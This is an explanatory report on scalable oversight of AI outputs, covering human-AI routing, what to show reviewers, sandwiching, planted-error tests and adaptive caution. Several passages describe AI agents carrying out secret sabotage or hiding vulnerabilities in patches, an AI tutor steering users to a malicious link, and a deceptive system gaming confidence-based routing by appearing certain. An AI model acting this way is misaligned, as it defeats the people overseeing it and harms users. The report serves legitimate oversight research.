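The people who graded coherence didn't know which recommendation was right. Among the wrong recommendations, those written with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those written without it. A manager who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would have trusted the wrong ones more when they were written with AI.

The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the result shows how much a model's weakness can harm people's work, not how often users will encounter one. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that lessons in prompting make people do worse. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, which would probably find the details in the interviews. But the consultants were working in their own field, with their performance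 reviews at stake, and many still didn't notice that the AI was wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) in *Confirmation bias*, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison. If an AI is right 85% of the time and people 75%, a team that is right 80% of the time counts as doing worse, even though the AI has helped the people.

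Teams of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and gain quality when creating content. Checking is a kind of decision, so the loss of accuracy isn't encouraging for oversight. The teams usually did better than either people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts that are right 90% of the time, and a reviewer overrules 10% of them without being able to tell which are wrong. The reviewer corrects errors in 1% of all cases but introduces errors in 9%, so accuracy falls to 82%.

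The average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so it may partly reflect older AI systems or older ways of using them. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) still describes people as routinely failing to benefit from models that give them useful information.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

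Recchia and colleagues studied overseers who know that an AI is right most of the time but not always, which is the usual situation. They asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and then questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, which had been right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly.

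People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by accepting its answer every time.

Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not clearly better overall. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

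In a further study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would have this effect, because people tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe.

Counting the same evidence twice could have a similar effect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the value of AI advice depends on what it adds to the person's own information, and that people may combine the two badly. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident in a claim, then reads a web page that makes it four times as likely to be true as false. The reviewer should now be 80% confident. If the AI then endorses the claim because it read the same page, the reviewer has learned nothing new, but will become 94% confident if they treat the endorsement as independent and equally strong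 evidence.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with AI had outperformed both people alone and AI alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. Many may have given their own answer when they knew the subject and accepted the AI's when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it requires no skill at judging the AI's arguments, and it will help less as models learn more of what people know.

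### Sending each case to the better judge

Routing turns this strategy into an explicit rule. If the AI judges most cases and people judge the rest,

accuracy with routing = A + r × (h − a)

where A is the AI's accuracy on all cases and r is the share sent to people. On the cases sent to people, h is the people's accuracy and a is the AI's. Routing helps only if h is higher than a, and people can be worse than the AI overall and still be better on those cases.

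The simplest rule is to pick a threshold T, accept the AI's verdict if its confidence is above T, and ask a person otherwise.

Learning to defer is a more ambitious approach, in which a system learns when to decide and when to hand a case over. Ideally, it would send a case to a person if

P(person is right | case) > P(AI is right | case)

Suppose an AI is 60% confident in its answer to a quantum chemistry question and 60% confident about whether a customer's email is sarcastic. A reviewer without chemistry training might be right 30% of the time on the chemistry and 85% of the time on the email. A confidence threshold would treat the two cases alike, but a system trained on the reviewer's past verdicts to predict when the reviewer is right would hand over only the email. Training such a system takes many verdicts on cases with known answers, and its predictions will go out of date if the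 reviewer improves.

People can also do the routing themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of quiz matches, 23 expert players decided when to rely on 16 AI agents. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, although the players rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some wrong ones. When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting whether it was right. This is a serious problem for confidence-based routing, because routing matters only when the person and the AI would give different verdicts.

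### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested confidence-based routing on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The raters had to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers, who had already judged each sentence, served as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs with that verdict. If 20 of 33 outputs had the verdict "accurate", the confidence was about 0.61.

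The team also recruited 475 people online who had no special training in fact-checking. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 human ratings, and the majority rating was used. People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The table shows the results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
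|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People also found the low-confidence sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by about 11 points while the AI's fell by about 32. Sending those 280 sentences to people therefore produced

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

more correct verdicts. Dividing by 1,918 gives a gain of about 1.6 percentage points, which took the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant.

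Rating the 280 sentences also took about 61 hours of human work, at 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour. That is two hours for each additional correct verdict. Using one rater per sentence would take less work but be less accurate. In a later round, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time on these sentences, and that accuracy would have cut the gain to about 1 point.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person would have reviewed. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, while people were wrong on about 80 of their 280. Sending people more sentences wouldn't have solved this. At a threshold of about 0.74, people were also judging many sentences on which the AI was more accurate, and the benefit of routing disappeared.

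The main weakness of the result is that Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This tends to exaggerate the gain. A range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so the improvement probably isn't just luck, but a designer should expect a somewhat smaller gain on new cases.

### Evidence helped the raters, but verdicts misled them

The same team then tested whether the AI could help people with the cases that were difficult for it. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups, each given a different form of assistance. The groups saw various combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One group saw a short debate, with one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't.

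Only one form of assistance clearly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. It showed search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The table compares it with working alone and with a fuller display.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
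| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is worked out from the other figures. Raters who saw the full explanation and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, or following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Reporting only overall accuracy would have shown a small improvement and hidden the problem.

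Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw a confidence score with its verdict. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and every sentence in this set had a low one. Warning raters that the AI could be misleading didn't prevent over-reliance, and neither did an accuracy bonus that doubled their hourly pay.

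The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than without assistance, and may have ignored the arguments. The debate contained twice as much text as any other form of assistance, and the team hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Recchia and colleagues got a somewhat better result from arguments on both sides, but their participants could question the AI and spent about seven minutes on each question, compared with about four in this experiment.

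Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The raters' majority verdicts were right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. However, people who had taken part before could join this round, so practice may explain part of the rise.

A later round supports that suspicion. By then, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, counting individual ratings. Routing the difficult sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and showing them the evidence gave 90.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, now significantly lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

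The routing result is therefore stronger than the result for assistance. Routing helped in every round, but showing raters evidence helped them only when they were new. The cleanest estimate of its benefit is the rise from 67.3% to 73.3%, because those groups worked at the same time and shared no members.

### A broader test found almost no gain

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a much wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 cases included web-search questions, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Over 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered them.

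The researchers left out one set of 300 questions because the AI got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the remaining cases to choose thresholds and correct the confidence scores, and the other 952 to measure the results. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four cases, better than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

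The AI was wrong and the majority of people right in only 8.9% of cases, so perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points. The rules actually used added about a twentieth of that.

The AI's confidence didn't pick out those cases. It did predict the AI's own errors to some extent, with an AUROC of about 0.80 in a sample of 191 cases from all the fields. But low confidence mostly identified questions that people also found hard. On 122 of the cases where the AI was least sure, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 35.2% of the time.

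On the deception transcripts, confidence was useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Correcting the scores can't fix this, because right and wrong verdicts that were both scored 90% will still have the same score if it is lowered to 60%.

Part of this failure may come from incorrect labels. In SHADE-Arena, one of the three deception sets, AI agents had a normal task and a secret harmful one. Xu and colleagues labelled an agent innocent if it completed the normal task but not the harmful one. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed would so count as innocent, and a checker that called it suspicious would be marked wrong. SHADE-Arena was also the main reason for the poor AUROC.

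### Why the two studies differ

The routing formula explains most of the difference. The result depends on how people compare with the AI on the cases they receive, and that comparison was nearly opposite in the two studies.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People right, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI right, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
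| People right, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing unassisted cases | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

In the fact-checking study, the AI was often unsure about things an ordinary person could look up, but in the broader study it was often unsure about questions that most people without specialist training could not answer. The participants were not experts, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

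The two studies' results are closer when their tasks are similar. On the 180 web-search questions in the broader study, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues found. The gain amounts to only three questions, so the exact match is a coincidence. But people answered nine of the 20 least certain questions correctly and the AI answered six, which also favors routing. Routing by confidence may work for facts that people can look up and fail in most other fields.

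The methods also differed. Xu and colleagues measured the gain on cases they hadn't used to choose the thresholds, which is a fairer test. They also let participants consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made the participants' mistakes more like the AI's.

Both studies used models much weaker than the best models of late 2026. People will probably do better than stronger models in fewer cases, but those cases might be easier to find if the models' confidence becomes a better indicator of whether they are right.

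Confidence isn't the only possible routing signal. When Xu and colleagues read the cases on which people and the AI disagreed, they found patterns in the errors:

- On web-search questions, people did better at simple lookups, such as finding an actor's oldest film. The AI did better when a question required several linked facts.
- In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. The AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links.
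- In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI caught small departures from the instructions, such as a wrong payment amount.

A designer could route cases by these features instead of by confidence. Nobody has tested this yet, and the patterns come from small numbers of cases that the researchers sorted after seeing the results.

### Splitting one case between a person and an AI

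A system can send a person only the difficult parts of a case. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each case it was least certain about into smaller questions and answer them. People answered the questions where its confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final verdict.

This worked when the parts were independent. On the 20 web-search questions, accuracy with this method was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI. On 12 graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 8%, compared with 50% for people alone. Some of those questions required several kinds of expert knowledge at once. On others, the AI was confident in wrong intermediate answers and sent nothing to a person.

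Every final verdict on the deception transcripts was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people never had a chance to judge that.

This test included only 17 deception cases, and better instructions might prevent the failure. Still, the designer should choose the central question in advance and always give it to a person along with the original material, whatever smaller questions the AI adds.

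### Conditions to check before routing

A designer can find out whether routing is worthwhile by having both people and the AI judge a few hundred cases with known answers in each field. The reviewers should be the people who will do the work, with the time and tools they will have. The designer should check that:

1. **People are better on the cases they would receive.** Their overall accuracy doesn't settle this. With 280 low-confidence cases, the difference between people and the AI has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. With 50 cases, it is about 18 points.
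2. **There are enough cases that only people get right.** Their share of all cases is the most that routing could add. If it is 2%, even a perfect rule adds only 2 points.
3. **The routing signal works when people and the AI disagree.** Confidence can look informative across all cases because both find the same ones easy. The designer should calculate its AUROC using only the disagreements.
4. **The gain appears on new cases.** The designer should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the gain on another.
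5. **The gain justifies the human time.** Reviewers might catch more errors by spending those hours on something else.

The designer should also measure false acceptances and false alarms separately. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which made sense in their experiment. In practice, that verdict is useful because the system can hold the output until someone better qualified reviews it.

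The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Only people right | AI right, low confidence | People right, low confidence | AUROC when they disagree | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product facts | 7% | 58% | 72% | 0.74 | Route by confidence |
| Tax questions | 3% | 45% | 38% | 0.66 | Find expert reviewers |
| Suspicious behaviour | 14% | 70% | 71% | 0.51 | Have both check every case |

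When checking for suspicious behaviour, people catch many things the AI misses, but confidence doesn't indicate which ones. If both check every case and either can raise an alarm, they will miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms, and people will have far more cases to review.

A rule that compares a person's confidence with the AI's saves little human work, because the person has to judge each case first. People's confidence may also be only slightly more reliable than the AI's. Margondai and colleagues list calibration among the advantages people still have over frontier AI, but the participants in Xu and colleagues' study were only slightly better calibrated than GPT-5-mini, with an expected calibration error of 0.158 against 0.182 before any correction.

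People should still review a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. In the fact-checking experiment, the cases the AI kept contained about 60% of the remaining errors, all of which it had made with fairly high confidence. A system trying to deceive its overseers could also exploit confidence-based routing by appearing certain.

In some fields, no group of available reviewers will be more accurate than the AI. Jain and colleagues give reasons besides accuracy to keep people involved in those fields. An attack or a training process that exploits an AI checker's weakness may not fool a person. Overseers may not trust the AI enough to leave it unsupervised, and questions about what people want need human answers. These are good reasons for random reviews and for human decisions about standards, but not for letting a less accurate reviewer overrule the AI case by case.

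### What to show reviewers

For cases sent to people, the best-supported choice is to show the evidence the AI found and hide its conclusion. The evidence should be quotations with links to their sources, ideally with a program confirming that each quotation appears in its source, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The AI does the searching, which it may do well even when it draws the wrong conclusion. This recommendation rests mainly on one experiment with an old model and inexperienced raters, so a designer should test it against giving reviewers no AI help.

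The case for showing people the AI's likely answers is weaker. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the cases where the AI was least certain, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from cases where the AI's main answer was right. When the main answer was wrong, participants still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time, and they tended to settle on the first suggestion when the second was correct.

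The researchers call this over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants were right 24.6% of the time with its suggestions and 19.3% of the time without them, a difference that could be chance. So the suggestions probably did no harm, but they gave little help with the errors people were there to catch.

Reviewers can also record their own verdict before they see anything from the AI. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that this can reduce over-reliance. It takes longer, and reviewers may become attached to a wrong first answer, so it makes most sense when a false acceptance would have serious consequences.

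AI critiques are harder to fit into this advice because they give people a conclusion as well as a place to look. As a reasonable compromise, the critic could identify the suspect passage and supply evidence, such as a failing test or a conflicting source, without giving a verdict on the output. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with an ordinary critique.

Whatever the display includes, the designer should measure reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and compare both with unassisted reviewers' accuracy. Every form of assistance in the fact-checking experiment also made raters slower, so reviewers with AI help may have time for fewer cases.

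These measurements need repeating as reviewers gain experience. A display that helps new staff could hold them back a few months later, and the designer won't notice unless some reviewers keep working without it.

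## Testing the whole design, with a worked example

The parts of an oversight design can each do well in their own tests and still fail together. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors in general may catch far fewer of the errors that an AI critic has already missed, because those tend to be harder to spot. A designer has to test the whole design on outputs whose errors are already known. Such outputs are hard to find, because people need scalable oversight mostly for work they can't easily grade. Researchers therefore choose tasks that a few experts can grade, or plant the errors themselves.

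### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed the first approach in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the system's ability at the task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the oversight method to get reliable work out of the system, and the experts grade the results at the end without having helped. For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound health advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors would then judge the advice.

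In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants chatted with a language model about exam questions from MMLU and about stories of 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to read. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
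|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model together beat either alone but scored about 15 points below the experts. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Only the answer key could reveal this, which is the main reason to run such a test.

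Participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, so they had worked out for themselves part of where it was strong and weak. However, they saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers don't. The results also come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who, without help, did far better than the others.

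Sandwiching works only where experts are still better than the system. When a system has uneven abilities, experts may still be better at contract review but not at proofs.

### Does the method reward the truth?

A bad oversight method can still produce an accurate judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. If the system is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, even though the judge never checks the system's answers.

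Their benchmark measures how much the system gains by telling the truth. An AI argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. The agent score difference, or ASD, compares how far the judge believes it in each:

ASD = log(p_right) − log(p_wrong)

Here p_right is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the AI argues for it, and p_wrong is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the ASD is 0.

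In a small experiment with 100 school maths problems, the researchers used a version of the score that works out as twice the plain difference between the two probabilities. Halving their results gives these differences:

| Method | p_right − p_wrong |
|---|---|
| Debate | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 0.62 |
| One argument, no opponent | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions | 0.14 to 0.18 |

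Being able to question the AI made this judge much easier to mislead. But the only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and the lies came from models that the researchers had told to defend wrong answers. A system that deceived its overseers without being told to might argue differently.

A designer can borrow the idea by having the system defend both right and wrong outputs in each field and comparing how often the whole arrangement approves the right ones and the wrong ones. The audit of critics and judges described earlier tests only one part of that arrangement.

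### What planted errors can show

Planting errors takes less expert time than sandwiching. The designer inserts known mistakes into expert-approved outputs and counts how many get past every check.

Suppose the arrangement catches all 300 planted errors. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that miss rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of catching all 300. In general, if there are no misses in n planted errors, the designer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about

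3/n

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 planted errors. If the 300 errors are spread evenly over three fields, the limit for each field is 3%, so testing a system with uneven abilities requires a large set of planted errors in every field that matters.

The rule also applies to random samples of real outputs, but there the designer has to consider how thoroughly reviewers looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers the same advice. If reviewers find no errors in 300 approved outputs but would notice only 60% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

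The main doubt about planted errors is whether they resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy that the models quickly found nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

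*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that omissions were the hardest errors to spot, for people as well as models. The six models it tested noticed 30 to 68% of omissions in chains of reasoning about images, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions. A test that only inserts mistakes, and never removes anything, would therefore leave out the errors that checkers are worst at spotting.

The severity of the errors matters too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning preprints and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant. Almost every system caught fewer of the subtle ones. Designers should report the catch rate for each level separately, because a single rate would depend heavily on the mix of severities.

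Real errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. An inserted mistake often clashes with the text around it, but a system that misunderstands a contract will probably misunderstand it throughout, so the rest of what it writes will fit the error.

A designer can compare the results from planted errors with those from the system's natural mistakes, but needs many natural mistakes to do so. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) made this comparison for a checker that reviewed an AI agent's steps either one or three at a time. The catch rate differed between the two methods in the same direction for natural errors as for planted ones. The differences for natural errors were about 10 and 7 percentage points, but with samples of only 31 and 99, both could have been chance.

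Planted errors are a poor way to measure false alarms because, like the lists of known issues in code review, they don't cover every real flaw. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for example, counted real flaws as false alarms because nobody had planted them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a better combination of tests for its checker of AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to measure what the checker missed, and it caught 60% of them. To measure false alarms, they had people examine the 316 problems the checker reported in unaltered papers, and 83% were genuine.

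Reviewers may also be more alert in a test than in their daily work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked draft briefs, 30% of which contained errors. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The result comes from one AI model in a simulation, but people also tend to miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare.

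The most realistic test therefore mixes a few planted errors into ordinary work, at roughly the normal error rate. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the work goes out. This kind of test is slow. At two errors a week, it would take almost three years to reach 300, so most designers will also need to run a larger test all at once.

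### When the answer key is wrong

A test can also mislead because the experts made mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several wrong, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answers were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two questions also left a convention unclear, so the team had to accept more than one answer.

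When real errors are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort a test of a checker. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the answer key marks those 50 as wrong along with 19 (2%) of the 950 right ones. A perfect checker would approve those 19, so it would appear to miss 19 of 69 errors, or 28%. The designer might then replace it with a worse checker that happens to agree with the key.

Experts should therefore re-examine every case where the checker and the key disagree, without knowing which gave which verdict. That won't find mistakes that the key and the system share, so they should also re-examine a random sample of the agreements. Shared mistakes are more likely if the experts used AI to prepare the key, as some of the physicists did.

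### Adjusting caution while the system runs

A test measures a design at one moment, but a designer can also adjust it continuously. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a conformal method, meaning one that uses observed errors to keep an error rate near a chosen target. It works like this:

1. An AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
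2. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, also score each action. An action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the fallback.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the level of caution.
4. Once the result is known, the system updates its caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and an η of 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful one, so the rate of harm settles at no more than about one in 20.

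Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions,

average loss ≤ α + [(λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1]/n

where λ_max is the level of caution at which the system always chooses the fallback. If λ_max is 3 and λ starts at 0, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000. This holds whatever tasks arrive, even if an adversary chooses them.

The researchers tested the method on 300 software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote three patches, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. A weaker model, called ten times, acted as the overseers. When the target for compromised patches was 5%, 5.0% of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability, but the agent solved only 14.3% of the problems. Without oversight, it solved 29.0%, and 55.0% of the patches were compromised. Always choosing the fallback, a minimal patch, solved 12.0%, so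 the method gave up most of the benefit of the stronger patches.

The guarantee assumes that the fallback never does harm, that the overseers give every other action at least some penalty, and that somebody observes the loss after each action. Short delays and random noise in the observations weaken the guarantee only slightly, but consistently missing some harms is more serious. If the checkers notice only half of all harmful outcomes, the recorded rate could be 5% when the true rate is 10%.

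The method also controls a long-run average, so Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to rare catastrophes. As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results in one field. A designer could give each field its own λ, but each field would then need its own long run of observations.

### Do people still understand the work?

Oversight can also decay because people keep approving work they no longer understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found signs of this in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Better code might explain part of the fall, but less thorough reviewing is a likely cause.

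They propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and call in the people responsible at short notice. Without AI help, those people have to explain its design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They also need a reasonable grasp of the results, but they don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, since nobody can do that fully. At least one person must give an adequate answer on each important aspect. If the group fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the group has filled the gap in its understanding.

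Random audits can detect a widespread problem fairly cheaply. If people would fail a share f of audits, the chance that n audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90.

Nobody has piloted these audits yet, and passing one doesn't prove that a reviewer catches errors. A mathematician can understand a proof's strategy and still overlook a wrong sign. An audit is most useful for finding approvals that reviewers gave without judging the work. A smaller team could imitate one by choosing a few approved outputs and asking the reviewers to explain, without AI, why each is right and what would have made them reject it.

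### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system produces 500 proofs, 300 code changes and 200 research reports. It gets 5% of the proofs, 10% of the code changes and 30% of the reports wrong, which makes 115 errors. An AI critic catches 80% of the errors in proofs, 80% in code and 30% in reports. The team has time for 200 human reviews. In the work they review, people catch 20% of the errors that the critic missed in proofs, 60% in code and 60% in reports. Somebody corrects every error that the critic or a reviewer catches.

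The simplest plan is to have people review a random fifth of each kind of work. A better plan replaces the critic with a proof checker that catches 95% of the errors in proofs, and has people read every report.

| | Proofs | Code | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 25 | 30 | 60 | 115 |
| Left after the AI critic | 5 | 6 | 42 | 53 |
| Left after random human review | 4.8 | 5.3 | 37.0 | about 47 |
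| Left with the proof checker and people on reports | 1.3 | 6 | 16.8 | about 24 |
| The same, if people catch only 30% in reports | 1.3 | 6 | 29.4 | about 37 |

Random review removes only six errors, because reviewers spend most of their time on work with few errors left to find. The value of a review depends on how many errors the critic missed and how many of those errors people can catch. Per hundred reviews, people would find about 13 errors in reports, one in code, and 0.2 in proofs. Moving reviewers to the reports accounts for most of the drop from 47 errors to 24, and the proof checker removes only three or four more.

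The proof checker misses 5% because a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. To build its dataset, *FormalRx* (2026) used a model to alter formal statements so that they no longer matched the original claims, and about 56,000 of 70,000 still compiled. Those mismatches were deliberate, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen by accident.

The least certain number in the example is the 60% catch rate for reports. If the true rate is 30%, about 37 errors remain instead of 24. The plan is still better than random review, which would then leave about 50. The team can choose the plan without knowing the exact rate, but can't promise a particular level of quality. To measure the rate, the team could give reviewers 40 faulty reports that the critic had approved, mixed with sound ones. A result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, small enough to rule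 out 30%.

Under the plan, there is also no human review of code that the critic has approved. If the critic's catch rate in code fell from 80% to 40%, another 12 errors would get through unnoticed. Moving 20 of the 200 reviews to a random sample of approved code would let about two more errors through per batch, but after 15 batches the team would have checked 300 approved changes.

False alarms would take up time too. If the critic flagged 10% of the good code changes, somebody would have to separate 27 false alarms from 24 real errors.

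### When to test again

Four events call for a new test, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong:

- **A new model.** A newer checker isn't necessarily better. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, a gap small enough to be chance but no sign of progress. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three frontier models the same prompt and found that their catch rates differed by about 50 points. A new version of the system that produces the work also calls for a test, because it may make different mistakes.
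- **A new kind of task.** Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, which looks up cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning it caught 53%, and three other systems did slightly better.
- **More practised reviewers.** *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved 14.5 percentage points more of it in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned to trust good code or may have stopped looking closely, and planted errors could show which. Practice can also make help unnecessary, as when Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved and stopped benefiting from AI assistance.
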